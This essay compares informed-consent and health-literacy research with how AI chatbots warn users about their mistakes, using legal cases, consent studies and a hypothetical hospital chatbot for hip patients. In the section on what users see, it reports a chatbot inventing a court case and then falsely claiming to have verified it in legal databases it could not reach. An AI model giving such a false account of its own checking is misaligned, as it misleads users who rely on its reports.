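# Disclosing an AI system's limits to users: what patient information and health literacy research show

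## How patients came to be informed, and what AI users are told

Disclosure means giving a person information about a treatment or a product, whether or not that person reads or understands it. A surgeon who lists the risks of an operation makes a disclosure, and so does a company that prints "AI can make mistakes" under its chatbot's text box. American courts began to require doctors to explain risks in the late 1950s, and researchers have since studied many times what patients took in. Companies that sell AI products have a similar task, and they mostly use one short line of text for it.

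### Care led by the physician

For most of medicine's history, doctors treated information as theirs to manage. The Hippocratic writings of ancient Greece advised physicians to work while "concealing most things from the patient". Beauchamp and Faden (1995), in *Informed Consent*, trace the same attitude through to the nineteenth century. Thomas Percival, an English physician, held in 1803 that a patient's right to the truth lapsed when the truth might do harm, and the American Medical Association adopted his position almost unchanged in its code of 1847. Doctors saw this as kindness. Worthington Hooker, a Connecticut physician, attacked the practice in 1849 because he thought deception damaged medicine and society in the long run, but he did not argue that patients should make the decisions.

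The habit of withholding diagnoses from patients persisted into the 1960s. *Telling the patient* (1995) recounts that in 1960 the cardiologist Paul Wood rebuked a student for mentioning an enlarged heart where the patient could hear. In 1961, 90% of the physicians who answered a questionnaire preferred not to tell cancer patients their diagnosis. In 1977 researchers gave the same questionnaire to 699 medical staff at a university hospital, and *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient* (1979) reports that 97% of the 264 who replied preferred to tell. Fewer than four in ten replied, and doctors who favoured openness may have been more likely to do so, but that bias would have to be enormous to explain the whole change since 1961.

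Courts had been pushing in the same direction. Informed consent is permission from a patient who has been told what matters about the choice and is free to refuse. Under the older common law, a surgeon who operated without permission committed battery, but one who had permission needed to explain little beyond the name of the procedure. In 1957 a California court used the phrase "informed consent" for the first time and extended the doctor's duty to include explaining risks and alternatives. Judges and legislatures have disagreed ever since about how much a doctor must tell. Childress and Childress (2020), in *What Does the Evolution From Informed Consent to Shared Decision Making Teach*, observe that the early doctrine dealt almost exclusively with what the physician disclosed and hardly at all with what the patient understood.

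### The 1982 report

*Making Health Care Decisions* (1982), a report by the President's Commission, marked the turn away from that view. The US Congress had asked the Commission, whose members included physicians, scientists and lawyers, to study the ethical and legal side of informed consent. The Commission concluded that a doctor does not obtain valid consent just by reading out a list of risks. Doctor and patient have to respect each other and reach the decision together, which the Commission called "shared decisionmaking". As clinicians now use the term, shared decision making means that clinician and patient choose together, using both the evidence and the patient's aims.

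The Commission contrasted this with two positions that it thought had made the debate sterile. One was medical paternalism, in which the doctor decides in the patient's medical interest. The other was patient sovereignty, in which the doctor supplies facts and skills and carries out the patient's orders. It argued against both on the grounds that medicine often has no single right answer. A patient with a slipped disc, for example, can have surgery or rest in bed and take medication, and even a physician may be unable to say which is better. Someone who grew depressed during an earlier long spell in bed may sensibly prefer surgery despite its greater risk. The doctor therefore has to ask about such experiences and explain the risk so that the patient can weigh it.

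The Commission also paid for a survey in which the polling firm Louis Harris and Associates telephoned 1,250 adults and 800 physicians and asked them what "informed consent" meant. The phrase had been in the law for 25 years by then. Among the public, 21% did not know. Of those who gave a real answer, 44% said that the patient agrees to treatment, and many of them added that this meant letting the doctor do whatever seemed necessary. Only 11% mentioned the patient's understanding. Among the physicians, only 9% connected the term with a patient making a choice or stating a preference.

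The Commission's own studies disagreed. In the Harris surveys, doctors and patients alike described ample disclosure, good understanding and shared decisions. Researchers who observed hospital wards and clinics almost never saw the process that the Commission considered ideal. The Commission explained that surveys tend to overstate how often doctors disclose things, while the observers had worked mainly in teaching hospitals, where several doctors look after one patient and each may assume that another has explained things. Both distortions probably contributed. Most of what is known about the habits of AI users also comes from asking them, so it may be unreliable in the same way.

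A separate team followed patients who refused treatment and found that they usually refused because they had been given too little information. Doctors had long feared the opposite, that frank explanation would frighten people away from care they needed.

The Commission explained how consent forms had come to replace conversation. Consent cases reach court after an injury, so courts focus on whether the doctor mentioned the particular risk that came true, and a signature is convenient evidence. Doctors came to believe, probably wrongly, that a signature fulfilled their duty even if the patient was drowsy or the form was full of jargon. The Commission did not expect more law to solve this and put more hope in changes to practice. One of the techniques it wanted studied was having patients state, aloud or in writing, their own understanding of the treatment they had agreed to.

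### Laws and models after 1982

The Patient Self-Determination Act of 1990, in force in the United States since December 1991, requires hospitals and other providers to give adult patients written information about their rights under state law. These include the right to accept or refuse treatment, according to the text reprinted in Louisiana State University's *The Duty To Counsel*. Providers must also tell patients about advance directives, which are instructions for their care in case they can no longer speak for themselves. The Act requires providers to tell people about rights they already had and created no new ones. This duty still appears in nearly the same words in eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

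Other countries passed broader patient rights laws during the 1990s. *Shared decision-making in Israel* (Miron-Shatz, Golan and colleagues, 2012) describes one of them, Israel's Patients' Rights Law of 1996. The law requires clinicians to explain the diagnosis and prognosis, the proposed treatment with its likely benefits and its risks, and the alternatives, including no treatment. It goes further than the American law by requiring clinicians to give this information as early as possible, and in the way that best enables the patient to understand it and choose freely. In 1999 Israel's Supreme Court ruled that interference with a patient's autonomy is a harm in itself, for which a court can award damages even if nobody can show that the missing information caused an injury.

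Miron-Shatz and colleagues examined what 613 patients remembered under this demanding law after invasive procedures in Israeli hospitals. Of these patients, 98% remembered signing a consent form. Depending on the setting, 39% to 60% remembered an explanation of the risks, and 8% to 40% remembered any discussion of alternatives. Some patients may have forgotten a proper explanation, but for someone who has to make a decision, that differs little from never having heard one. Yet 80% rated the decision-making process as good or very good, whether or not they could recall the information, so their satisfaction did not show whether the disclosure had worked.

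While legislators wrote duties, scholars tried to define "shared decision making". The phrase may go back to a 1972 article by the ethicist Robert Veatch, but most authors date the idea from the Commission's report. In the 1990s Charles and colleagues defined it formally. *AI-Simulated Patients for Training Shared Decision-Making* summarises their definition in four elements: at least two people take part, share information with each other, deliberate together about the options, and agree on a decision. Other definitions followed, and Makoul and Clayman counted 31 different concepts in a review that *Ethics of Nudging in the COVID-19 Crisis* describes. They merged the common parts into one model, and one of the model's essential elements is a check that the patient has understood.

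Elwyn, Frosch and colleagues (2012), in *Shared Decision Making*, wanted a model that clinicians could remember during a working day. The clinician first explains that there is more than one reasonable option ("choice talk"). The clinician then describes the benefits and harms of each ("option talk"), often using a decision aid, which is a leaflet, video or web tool that lays out the options and helps people weigh them. Finally, the clinician helps patients work out what matters most to them ("decision talk"). Elwyn and colleagues revised the model in 2017 and, as *From consultation to choice* notes, replaced "choice talk" with "team talk", an invitation to work on the problem together.

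By 2019 Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, would pay for certain heart procedures only after a shared decision making encounter. Ordinary practice is less consistent. *Shared decision making*, a review of the approach in asthma care, reports that about 98% of US allergy specialists know of it and say they use it with 44% of their patients, but only 22% of patients noticed any elements of it in their appointments. Four decades earlier, the Commission had found much the same gap between what doctors reported and what patients experienced.

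### Health literacy and AI literacy

Even when a clinician follows every step of these models, the patient may still not understand. Health literacy is the ability to find, understand and use health information to make decisions. *Shared decision-making for older adults with cardiovascular disease* (Backman, Levine and colleagues, 2019) quotes the World Health Organization's definition, which also includes the motivation to do so and covers social as well as cognitive skills. Researchers began to measure health literacy in the early 1990s. In one early test, patients read a list of medical words aloud. In another, a few years later, they worked from materials such as a prescription label or an appointment slip.

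Doctors can easily miss low health literacy. Backman and colleagues describe older heart patients who nod, say "okay", make a joke or change the subject to hide that they have not understood. Some have a cognitive impairment, and others did not hear. Disabling hearing loss affects a quarter of people between 65 and 74 and more than half of those over 75, and a patient who has already asked twice may be too embarrassed to ask again. For this reason, the most relevant research defines comprehension as understanding that a person shows in a test, for instance by explaining or applying the information, rather than by signing a form or saying they understand.

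AI literacy, a newer counterpart to health literacy, is knowledge of how AI systems work and fail, and the ability to use that knowledge to judge their answers. Researchers have not agreed on a standard list of what it includes. In 2025, Annapureddy, Fornaroli and Gatica-Perez proposed twelve competencies for generative AI, including the ability to assess whether an output is accurate and relevant, which is a lot to expect of someone who wants to know whether a rash needs a doctor.

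### What an AI user sees

ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in late 2022, runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that answers in ordinary language. *ChatGPT Disclaimers* reproduces the opening notice that early users had to click through. It warned that the system might occasionally produce incorrect or misleading information and was "not intended to give advice". By 2023, a standing line warned of inaccurate information about "people, places, or facts". The programmer Simon Willison thought this a massive understatement. In *ChatGPT should include inline tips*, he gives the example of a citation ChatGPT produced for a court case that did not exist. When challenged, ChatGPT responded with an apology and a statement that, on double-checking, the case was real and could be found in legal databases, though it had no access to any such database.

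*Users Need to Know When They're Doing Factual Research*, a user's post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the newer wording: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important information." This version no longer mentions advice, but it adds an instruction to check. Other products carry similar lines, most often below the text box, according to *AI patterns library*, a catalogue of designs from the software firm TechMagic. Such a line is a general warning, which means it stays the same whatever the question or answer, whether that is a recipe or a drug dose.

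Companies say more about their systems' limits in their policies and terms of service. One of OpenAI's policy documents, recorded in March 2026 by ConductAtlas' *ChatGPT Factual Accuracy Disclaimer*, explains that the system predicts the words most likely to come next and that these may not be the most accurate ones. Terms of service go further. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) quotes Anthropic's, which state in capital letters that people use the service "solely at your own risk". As with the consent form, the full account of what can go wrong is in a document that determines who bears the loss, while users see the short version.

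Warnings can also appear inside the answer itself, where they can fit the question. In medicine these have nearly vanished. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 real patient questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, three times each, and looked for any statement that the model was not qualified to give medical advice. Such statements appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers on mental health but only 0.3% of those on medication safety and drug interactions. The study did not count plain advice to see a doctor, which may well still be common. It also used a programming interface, so its figures exclude the fixed warning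 in the app, and its newest models date from early 2025. Even so, the decline means that users depend more on that general warning.

Most of the public now sees that line. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) cites Ipsos polling in which the share of US respondents who said they never used AI tools fell from 26% in November 2025 to 17% in April 2026. Its authors, from Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. In that sample, 17% used generative AI only for personal tasks and 3% only for work, so many people had no employer's rules on when to check an answer.

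Kelley and colleagues found that 70% of respondents already thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does. They also asked respondents to highlight what they found helpful or unhelpful in sample notices. "Verify the results" drew about four favourable marks for every unfavourable one, while "AI can make mistakes" drew about 1.5. Several people wanted to know how they were supposed to check. Because respondents were shown the sentences and asked for an opinion, the exercise does not measure how many users notice such a line when they are busy with something else.

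Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they check results at least some of the time. These answers may overstate how much people check, since everybody in the 1982 surveys also described good practice. About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know, which doesn't catch errors that look correct.

### Five links between telling and doing

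Backman and colleagues remark that information in a consultation "has no value unless it can be given, received, and processed". For a disclosure to work, the sequence is a little longer. Somebody has to give the information, and the recipient has to notice it, understand it, apply it to their own case, and act on it. A disclosure can fail at any of these steps, even if the earlier ones succeeded.

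Boxes of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) carry a warning not to take it with anything else that contains paracetamol, because too much can damage the liver. A woman with flu who has the box in her hand may never read the warning, or may take it for a vague caution about mixing medicines. She may understand it well enough to explain it, then drink a cold remedy without realising that it also contains paracetamol. Or she may check the sachet, see that it does, and drink it anyway because it is two in the morning and her head hurts. In the last two cases, a researcher who tested only whether she could explain the warning would record a success.

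The warning under a chatbot seems to fail at a similar point. People know that AI makes mistakes in general, but they have to work out unaided whether a particular answer is one of them. The user who quoted ChatGPT's warning on the forum made much the same complaint, that people drift from creative help into factual research without noticing and then meet plausible mistakes. People in this position have read the warning and agree with it, but they do not connect it with the answer on the screen.

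People may not need to understand a warning for it to change what they do. A woman with flu might put back a sachet containing paracetamol because the red lettering looked serious, even if she has no idea what paracetamol is. A patient might ask for a second opinion because the surgeon's list of risks was so long. Years of small grey warnings might make chatbot users somewhat more careful, even if none of them could explain what an LLM gets wrong, or why. If so, a company could do some good with a notice that hardly anyone understands. If not, the notice changes only who takes the blame. The central question for both patients and AI users is therefore whether information they receive but do not understand changes their behaviour at all.

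## Deciding what a disclosure is for

Most consent forms and AI notices serve some mixture of three purposes: making a person's permission valid, helping people decide better, and protecting the discloser from blame. A notice that changes only who takes the blame works if it was meant to protect the company, but not if it was meant to protect users. Each purpose calls for different evidence, so anyone who wants to know whether a disclosure works has to decide which purposes they care about.

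### What would count as success

Some acts, such as cutting a patient open, are wrong without permission. Consent is valid if it releases the surgeon from the duty not to cut. A disclosure meant to make consent valid succeeds or fails when the patient agrees. It does not fail just because the patient chose badly, since people are entitled to permit things that turn out to be bad for them.

If a disclosure is meant to help people decide better, it works when their choices fit their own aims more often than they would have without it. A single case proves little, because patients may be pleased with an operation or regret it however well they understood the risks. Researchers therefore have to compare what people chose or did after receiving the information with what similar people did without it.

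A disclosure meant to protect the discloser succeeds if a court or regulator accepts it, which may not require anyone to learn anything. *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) describes a North Carolina statute under which a signed form counts as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the patient did not. Under the same statute, a patient who heard no explanation has still validly consented if a reasonable person would have agreed after hearing one.

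US federal rules for research on human subjects forbid consent wording that makes participants waive legal rights or releases the investigator from liability for negligence, according to *Revised Common Rule Changes to the Consent Process and Consent Form*. Those rules do not apply to a chatbot's terms of service.

Different purposes also require different wording. A lawyer who wants protection will include every serious risk, but the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on informed consent points out that the resulting form may be too long for people to take in. Yet leaving out major risks to make the rest clearer also seems wrong. The entry suggests that disclosure may have some value apart from what the patient understands, such as making the discloser accountable. If a company publishes a list of its chatbot's known faults, journalists and regulators could use it to hold the company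 accountable even if no customer reads it.

### Does valid consent require understanding?

The main codes of research ethics treat consent as valid only if participants understand everything researchers must disclose. Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?*, call this the standard view and point out that it fits the facts badly. In one survey of US cancer patients who had joined clinical trials, 29% wrongly believed that the treatment under study had already been proven the best for their type of cancer, and another 40% were unsure. If these patients' consent was invalid, researchers have been gravely wronging participants on a large scale, yet hardly anyone has called for the trials to stop.

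Millum and Bromwich also describe a panel of experts who agreed on a list of facts that people must understand before they can validly consent to biobank research, which uses stored samples. The experts then learned that a third of potential participants still did not understand the whole list after reviewing it and retaking the test. For several of the facts, more than 30% of the panel were unwilling to turn away people who had not understood them. Either the experts lowered their standard to suit the data, or they had never fully believed in it.

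Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, explains why it is hard to avoid deciding what a disclosure is for. If patients must understand what doctors disclose, malpractice is widespread. And if no practical reform could make them understand it, requiring understanding would end valuable treatment and research.

An example makes the competing answers easier to compare. A man opens a chatbot for the first time, sees a notice that its answers may be wrong, and clicks "OK" without reading it. A week later he asks whether he can take ibuprofen with his blood pressure tablets. The chatbot's answer is wrong, and he follows it.

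#### Faden and Beauchamp: authorising and satisfying rules

Faden and Beauchamp argue that "informed consent" has two different meanings. The first is autonomous authorisation, in which a patient who has substantial understanding, and is substantially free of other people's control, intentionally authorises a professional to do something. Going along with a plan is not enough, and a patient who submits to a doctor as a child submits to a school principal's punishment has authorised nothing. Someone who authorises an operation takes on some of the responsibility for it and gives the surgeon the authority to proceed, and must understand that they are doing both. The second meaning, which Faden and Beauchamp call effective consent, is any consent that satisfies the rules of a hospital, a legislature or a court.

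Autonomous authorisation and effective consent can each occur without the other. In Faden and Beauchamp's example, a 19-year-old agrees to give a kidney to her injured twin after detailed discussions with the transplant team, in a state where the legal age for consenting to surgery is 21. She has autonomously authorised the operation, but her consent is not effective. The North Carolina patient who signs a form he doesn't understand has given effective consent without autonomously authorising anything. Autonomous authorisation doesn't require disclosure, since a doctor who needs an operation may already know everything relevant. Faden and Beauchamp still want people to judge consent rules by the autonomous authorisations that result. Better rules produce more of them, reject fewer of them and accept fewer consents that only look autonomous.

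The man's click is effective consent at most. He satisfied the company's procedure but did not knowingly take responsibility for anything. A software engineer who knows how LLMs fail might also click past the notice without reading it, and would be in much the same position as the doctor who needs an operation. The company's records would show the same click for both users. If Faden and Beauchamp are right, a count of clicks is no evidence of informed consent, and the company would have to find out what its users understand.

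#### Manson and O'Neill: waiving a particular right

In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, Manson and O'Neill (2007) treat consent as a communication in which a person waives some obligations and rights in a controlled and specific way. A patient who agrees to a blood test, for example, gives up the right not to be pricked by that needle but keeps every other right over her body. Manson and O'Neill argue that consent can never be fully specific or explicit, and that more specific consent is not always ethically better. In the chapter *How to rethink informed consent*, they criticise the usual picture of information as flowing from one person to another, because it hides the act of communicating.

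Scholars read them differently on how much a patient must know. Dougherty takes them to require that patients understand everything the doctor must disclose, including risks and alternatives, because otherwise communication has failed. But the *Stanford Encyclopedia* credits them with arguing that ready access to information about risks, in case patients suspect something is wrong, is enough to restore trust and deter abuse.

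On either reading, it is hard to find a right that the man waived by clicking "OK". The company did nothing to his body, and it did not need his permission to answer a question he typed himself. It would need permission for other things, such as sharing his medical questions with an advertiser. It might also like him to waive any claim for compensation, but a notice that answers may be wrong does not mention one. Such a notice is therefore a warning, closer to the label on a box of paracetamol than to a consent form. Valid permission is hardly an issue for most AI notices about mistakes, which leaves better decisions and protection from blame as their possible purposes.

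#### Millum and Bromwich: separate reasons to disclose and to understand

Millum and Bromwich reject the standard view using two imaginary drug trials. In the first, the drug has a risk that nobody has discovered. The researcher discloses the known risks and adds that there may be others, and the participant's consent seems plainly valid. In the second, the researcher knows about the extra risk but doesn't disclose it. The participant understands the same facts as in the first trial, yet his consent seems invalid. Since only the researcher's conduct has changed, Millum and Bromwich conclude that the main purpose of disclosure is to stop researchers from controlling people's decisions by controlling what they hear.

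They derive the duty to disclose from this. Researchers must tell people what they know if they have reason to think it is relevant to the decision and judge that the person would reasonably expect to hear it. They must also put it in a form the person can follow, because explaining risks in English to someone who speaks only Spanish controls that person's decision just as surely as saying nothing.

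The participant needs to understand far less. He has to know that someone is asking for his consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he would be agreeing to. If a doctor asks to take some blood, and the patient mishears this as a question about the traffic and answers yes, he has not consented. If he understands that the doctor will use a needle to take his blood, he can consent without knowing the risks.

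This seems to permit too much, as Millum and Bromwich acknowledge. They give the case of Billy, who has epilepsy and is joining an early trial of a brain implant. The doctor explains everything properly while Billy stares out of the window. He knows that surgeons will open his skull, so his permission may well be valid, but it would still be wrong to enrol him. Millum and Bromwich attribute this to a separate duty to promote good decisions, which becomes more demanding as the stakes rise. A researcher could accept Billy's level of attention for a blood sample, but not for brain surgery.

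In the case of the man with the blood pressure tablets, this approach means examining the company's conduct. Suppose its own tests had shown that the chatbot often gets drug interactions wrong. A notice that answers may be wrong would then resemble the researcher's remark that there may be unknown risks, when she was withholding one she knew about. Millum and Bromwich add that researchers risk invalidating consent if they keep using methods they know fail to convey the information when better ones are available. By the same reasoning, a company that knows its users click past a notice cannot keep treating it as an adequate explanation.

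#### Objections and a way through

Dougherty thinks this account's requirements for the person who consents are too weak. In Dougherty's view, consent is invalid if it results from the person being too poorly placed to decide, even if the other party could not have done more to help. Dougherty also proposes a principle that applies beyond consent, using an example adapted from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon. Officials dig up hazardous waste to move it, and a pedestrian who takes a shortcut through the site is injured. The officials cannot defend themselves by saying that the pedestrian chose to go there unless they first show that they kept the danger down and publicised it. This example fits the chatbot better than surgery does, because the man also encountered a danger that someone else had created. If he relied on the answer because the company failed to warn him properly, the company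 cannot use his click as a defence.

The *Stanford Encyclopedia* cites recent arguments by other philosophers that patients who understand little can still give valid consent if they know their grasp is poor and choose to go ahead anyway. A general warning might be enough for that kind of consent, but it would not help the man spot a bad answer.

The dispute matters a great deal to a surgeon, who needs valid permission before touching anyone. It matters less to someone designing an AI notice, because the man would be just as ill even if his click had given valid permission. The duty that Millum and Bromwich find in Billy's case is more relevant. The man needed the notice to help him decide whether to believe an answer about his medicine, and the way to test a notice for that is to see whether people who have it make fewer mistakes about which answers to believe.

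### How far an AI user resembles a patient

Medical research can predict what will help AI users only where their situation is like a patient's, which depends partly on who supplies the AI. The man used a public chatbot, but a hospital might give one to people recovering from a hip replacement, for questions about wounds, exercises and painkillers.

A clinician has a duty to act for the patient's good. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia*, doctors who discover that a patient has misunderstood a crucial risk should at least make some effort to explain it again, however good the first explanation was. Millum and Bromwich add a duty to keep up with the field, so a researcher who misses a well-publicised risk has failed as a professional even if she deceived nobody. The vendor of a public chatbot has never met the user, has a commercial interest in his return, and will probably never learn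 that he misunderstood. These differences considerably weaken the comparison between medical and chatbot disclosure, because some of the benefit of medical disclosure may come from the person who gives it rather than from the information.

Medicine has conflicts of interest too. Consent rules exist partly to protect research participants from investigators who are too eager to advance science or their own careers. When a hospital supplies the chatbot, its clinicians still owe their patients the same care as before, which includes finding out whether it answers questions about wounds well.

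Findings about surgical consent transfer poorly to everyday chatbot use. A person deciding on a hip replacement makes one large choice, usually with weeks to think about it. Someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a day has to decide whether to believe more than 3,600 answers a year, too many to have a consent conversation about each.

Other parts of medicine are much closer to AI use. A person with diabetes decides several times a day what to eat and, often, how much insulin to take, mostly without a clinician present. People use medicine labels in the same way. Doctors also don't seek consent for every small step. Faden and Beauchamp expect many routine, low-risk decisions to stay with the physician, and allow that a patient may authorise someone to act within general guidelines. An AI user can similarly settle on a policy, such as using the chatbot for recipes but never for doses, and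 a disclosure could help with that one decision. The hip patient's questions are narrower still, since they all concern one recovery over a few weeks.

**Alternatives.** The 1982 Commission held that valid consent requires information about alternative treatments. An instruction to check important information names no alternative. The difference comes more from how companies write their notices than from the situation itself, since the man with the blood pressure tablets could have asked a pharmacist or read the leaflet in the box. The vendor of a general chatbot cannot list alternatives for every question, but it could list them for common and dangerous ones. The hospital can do better by printing the ward's telephone number beside the chatbot. The comparison with medical consent therefore works well on this point.

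Medical techniques for explaining numbers assume a limited set of actions whose outcomes someone can count. For example, up to a third of people who have a lumbar puncture, in which a doctor puts a needle into the lower spine, get a headache afterwards, and a doctor can give every patient that figure. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* that nobody can reliably estimate how often a prompt to an LLM leads to harm, because people can ask anything and the answers vary from case to case.

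This is the most serious difference for anyone who hopes to borrow those techniques, but it is only a partial one. A company can ask its model a thousand questions about drug interactions and count the wrong answers, even if it cannot count the people who come to harm. Medical figures are also averages, and an individual's risk may be well above or below them. Doctors also obtain valid consent for new treatments whose risks nobody has measured, as long as they tell patients so. The hospital has the easiest task, because it can collect the questions its hip patients ask and have surgeons mark the answers. It would have to repeat this whenever the supplier changed the model.

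When a nurse asks to draw some blood, the nurse and the patient both rely on a lot that neither says. Millum and Bromwich observe that the patient has agreed to a small sample from the arm, and that a nurse who took two pints could not defend herself by quoting his words. In conversation, either person can ask what the other meant, but a line of text on a screen offers no such chance, and the company cannot see when the user is confused.

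In practice the contrast is smaller, because forms have replaced much of the talking in medicine. A chatbot is built for conversation, so it could ask the man which blood pressure tablets he takes before answering, and give him a warning that fits them. The designers chose to use the fixed line at the bottom of the screen instead. A chatbot may not notice his confusion as well as a good nurse does. But in the hospital a physiotherapist can introduce the chatbot in person, mention the kinds of question it gets wrong, and ask at the next appointment what the patient has been using it for.

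## Choosing which limitations to disclose

A physiotherapist who introduces a hospital's chatbot to a hip patient has perhaps two minutes to explain what it gets wrong, so she has to choose which limitations to mention. The chatbot may give last year's visiting hours, lack information about the patient's other illnesses, and sometimes classify an emergency as a minor complaint.

Suppose the hospital has collected 500 past questions from patients who needed to call the ward the same day, and the chatbot advised waiting in 20 of them, or 4%. In 14 of those 20, the patient described pain or swelling in the calf, which can be a sign of a blood clot after a hip replacement. The hospital therefore knows how often the chatbot misjudges urgency and which symptoms account for most of these errors.

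Courts have faced a similar question about which surgical risks doctors should disclose. Lawyers call information material if it is likely to matter to a person's decision, but judges have disagreed about whose view of what matters should count.

### Three legal tests

#### What a competent doctor would say

Under the professional standard, a doctor must tell patients what a competent doctor would tell them. A patient who sues usually needs other doctors to testify about what that is. English courts took this approach from *Bolam*, a 1957 case, and about half of American states still use some version of it.

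Hospital chatbots are too new for doctors to have settled habits about them. If most hospitals printed a warning that AI can make mistakes, a hospital that printed the same warning would probably meet the standard, even if it knew about the calves. American legal scholars have moved away from this deference to custom. In *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, cites a 2024 restatement of malpractice law under which doctors cannot defend poor care by showing that many colleagues provide the same.

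#### What a reasonable patient would want to know

In 1959, the surgeon William Spence operated on 19-year-old Jerry Canterbury's back without mentioning a risk of paralysis that he put at about 1%. Canterbury fell from his hospital bed the next day and was soon paralysed from the waist down. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court in Washington held that doctors cannot set the limits of their own duty to disclose, because the decision about treatment belongs to the patient. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant. Severity counts as well as likelihood, so even a very small chance of death or serious disability can be material.

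By this standard, the hospital has to disclose the chatbot's limitation concerning urgency. A clot can travel to the lungs and kill the patient, and calling the ward takes only a few minutes. The patient also cannot tell whether his question is urgent, since that is what he is asking. The hospital would not have to disclose that the chatbot gives out-of-date visiting hours, even if it did so often.

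The court added that a patient could win damages only if a reasonable person would have decided differently after hearing about the risk. It did not want to rely on the patient's own testimony, because anyone who has been injured may sincerely believe they would have refused. The same condition can help someone choose what to disclose. A hip patient who learns that the chatbot is wrong about 4% of urgent questions may not know how to use that figure, but one who learns that it is unreliable about calf pain can phone instead.

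#### What this patient would want to know

Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, was expecting a large baby and had told her obstetrician she was worried about its size. Women with diabetes had a 9% to 10% risk that the baby's shoulders would stick during a vaginal birth. The obstetrician did not mention this, because serious harm to the baby was rare and she believed that most women who heard about the risk would ask for a caesarean. The shoulders did stick, and Montgomery's son was born with severe disabilities. The obstetrician withheld the risk because she expected it to change her patients' decisions, but information that would do so is, roughly speaking, material.

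In *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire* (2015), the UK Supreme Court adopted the reasonable-patient standard and added that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or ought to know, that this particular patient would consider it significant. The judges declined to set a percentage above which a risk becomes material, and they warned that a doctor does not fulfil the duty to inform by bombarding a patient with technical information.

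A hip patient who has already had one clot, or who lives alone two hours from the hospital, has more reason than most to care about the chatbot's mistakes. The hospital has the earlier clot in its records and could easily ask about the patient's living situation. A purely subjective standard would require disclosing anything the patient would have wanted to hear, including things nobody could have guessed. The Supreme Court avoided that by limiting the duty to what the doctor knew or should have known.

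These tests govern consent to treatment, so a court might well treat a chatbot's dangerous answer as ordinary negligence. Still, *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* reports that legal scholars in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany expect existing legal concepts, such as material risk and reasonable alternatives, to apply to AI. It recommends telling patients in plain language about an interactive chatbot or a personal risk estimate, but not about software that corrects the grammar of a letter a clinician has approved.

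### The framework of Mello, Char and Xu

A large hospital may use dozens of AI tools, too many for a patient to consider each one. *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (Mello, Char and Xu, 2025) starts from the reasonable-patient standard and cites surveys in which 60% of US adults said they would be uncomfortable with a physician who relied on AI, and 63% said it was very true that they would want to be notified. By that evidence, nearly every tool might be material. But disclosing every tool would be impractical and could overwhelm patients and erode their trust, according to the summary of the paper's argument in the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*.

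Mello, Char and Xu therefore base the decision on two questions. The first is how great the risk of physical harm is, which depends on the tool, how likely its errors are to reach the patient, and how bad the result would be. The second is whether the patient can meaningfully act on the information, by opting out or by changing their own behaviour. Depending on the answers, the hospital should ask for the patient's consent, tell the patient without asking for consent, or do neither. Even where it does neither, it should be open at the organisational level about its use of AI and involve patients in governing that use.

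Asking whether a person could act on the information separates cases that look equally dangerous. Mello describes an imaginary tool that scans 60 factors in each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts a nurse when the risk of sepsis reaches 25%. The tool misses sepsis in a patient, Mr Park, whose vital signs were already unusual because of his other illnesses and recent surgery, and he dies. He could have done very little with a warning about the tool, but his nurse could have done a lot if someone had told her that the lack of an alert means less for patients with unusual baselines.

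For the hip patients, the answers to both questions favour disclosure, because the chatbot's errors reach them directly and they can call the ward. Yet such a chatbot falls outside the framework's stated scope. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) explains that the framework focuses on tools with human oversight because autonomous AI was rare in health care. In January 2026, six months after the framework was published, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI agent renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, with physicians checking its work only at first.

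Mello also lists what hospitals should disclose:

- the fact that they use the tool
- what it does
- roughly how it works, including the clinician's part
- why the organisation believes it improves care
- roughly how the organisation monitors its performance, including in subgroups of patients
- any choice the patient has about its use

Known failures are missing from this list. A hospital could tell its hip patients that a chatbot answers questions and judges their urgency, that it shortens waits, that surgeons review its answers every month, and that patients may telephone instead, without mentioning calf pain. Elsewhere in the presentation, Mello advises hospitals to ask developers what their tool did less well in testing and which problems they would train users to look out for. A hospital that follows this advice will already have the answers, and some of them belong on the patient's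 list too. The framework's question about whether patients can change their behaviour is a good reason to add them.

### Do clinicians have to mention AI at all?

Hatherley (2024) argues in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* that clinicians do nothing wrong by not telling patients they use AI. The argument covers systems that advise a clinician, such as one that predicts which intensive care patients will die within 30 days. Hatherley leaves open whether it might still be better to tell patients.

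Supporters of a duty to disclose often cite the risks of medical AI. A system can perform badly in a new hospital, become less accurate as the patient population changes, or work less well for some ethnic groups, and a clinician may not notice because its reasoning is opaque. Hatherley replies that a hospital with an unreliable system should fix it, restrict it or stop using it, because asking patients to accept the risk shifts responsibility away from the hospital, the developer and the regulator. Hatherley adds that nobody expects clinicians to disclose their own implicit biases, which also harm patients. This second reply is weaker because a hospital can measure how much worse a system does for one group, which it can rarely do with a doctor. Once the hospital has measured this, it is withholding a known risk if it doesn't tell patients.

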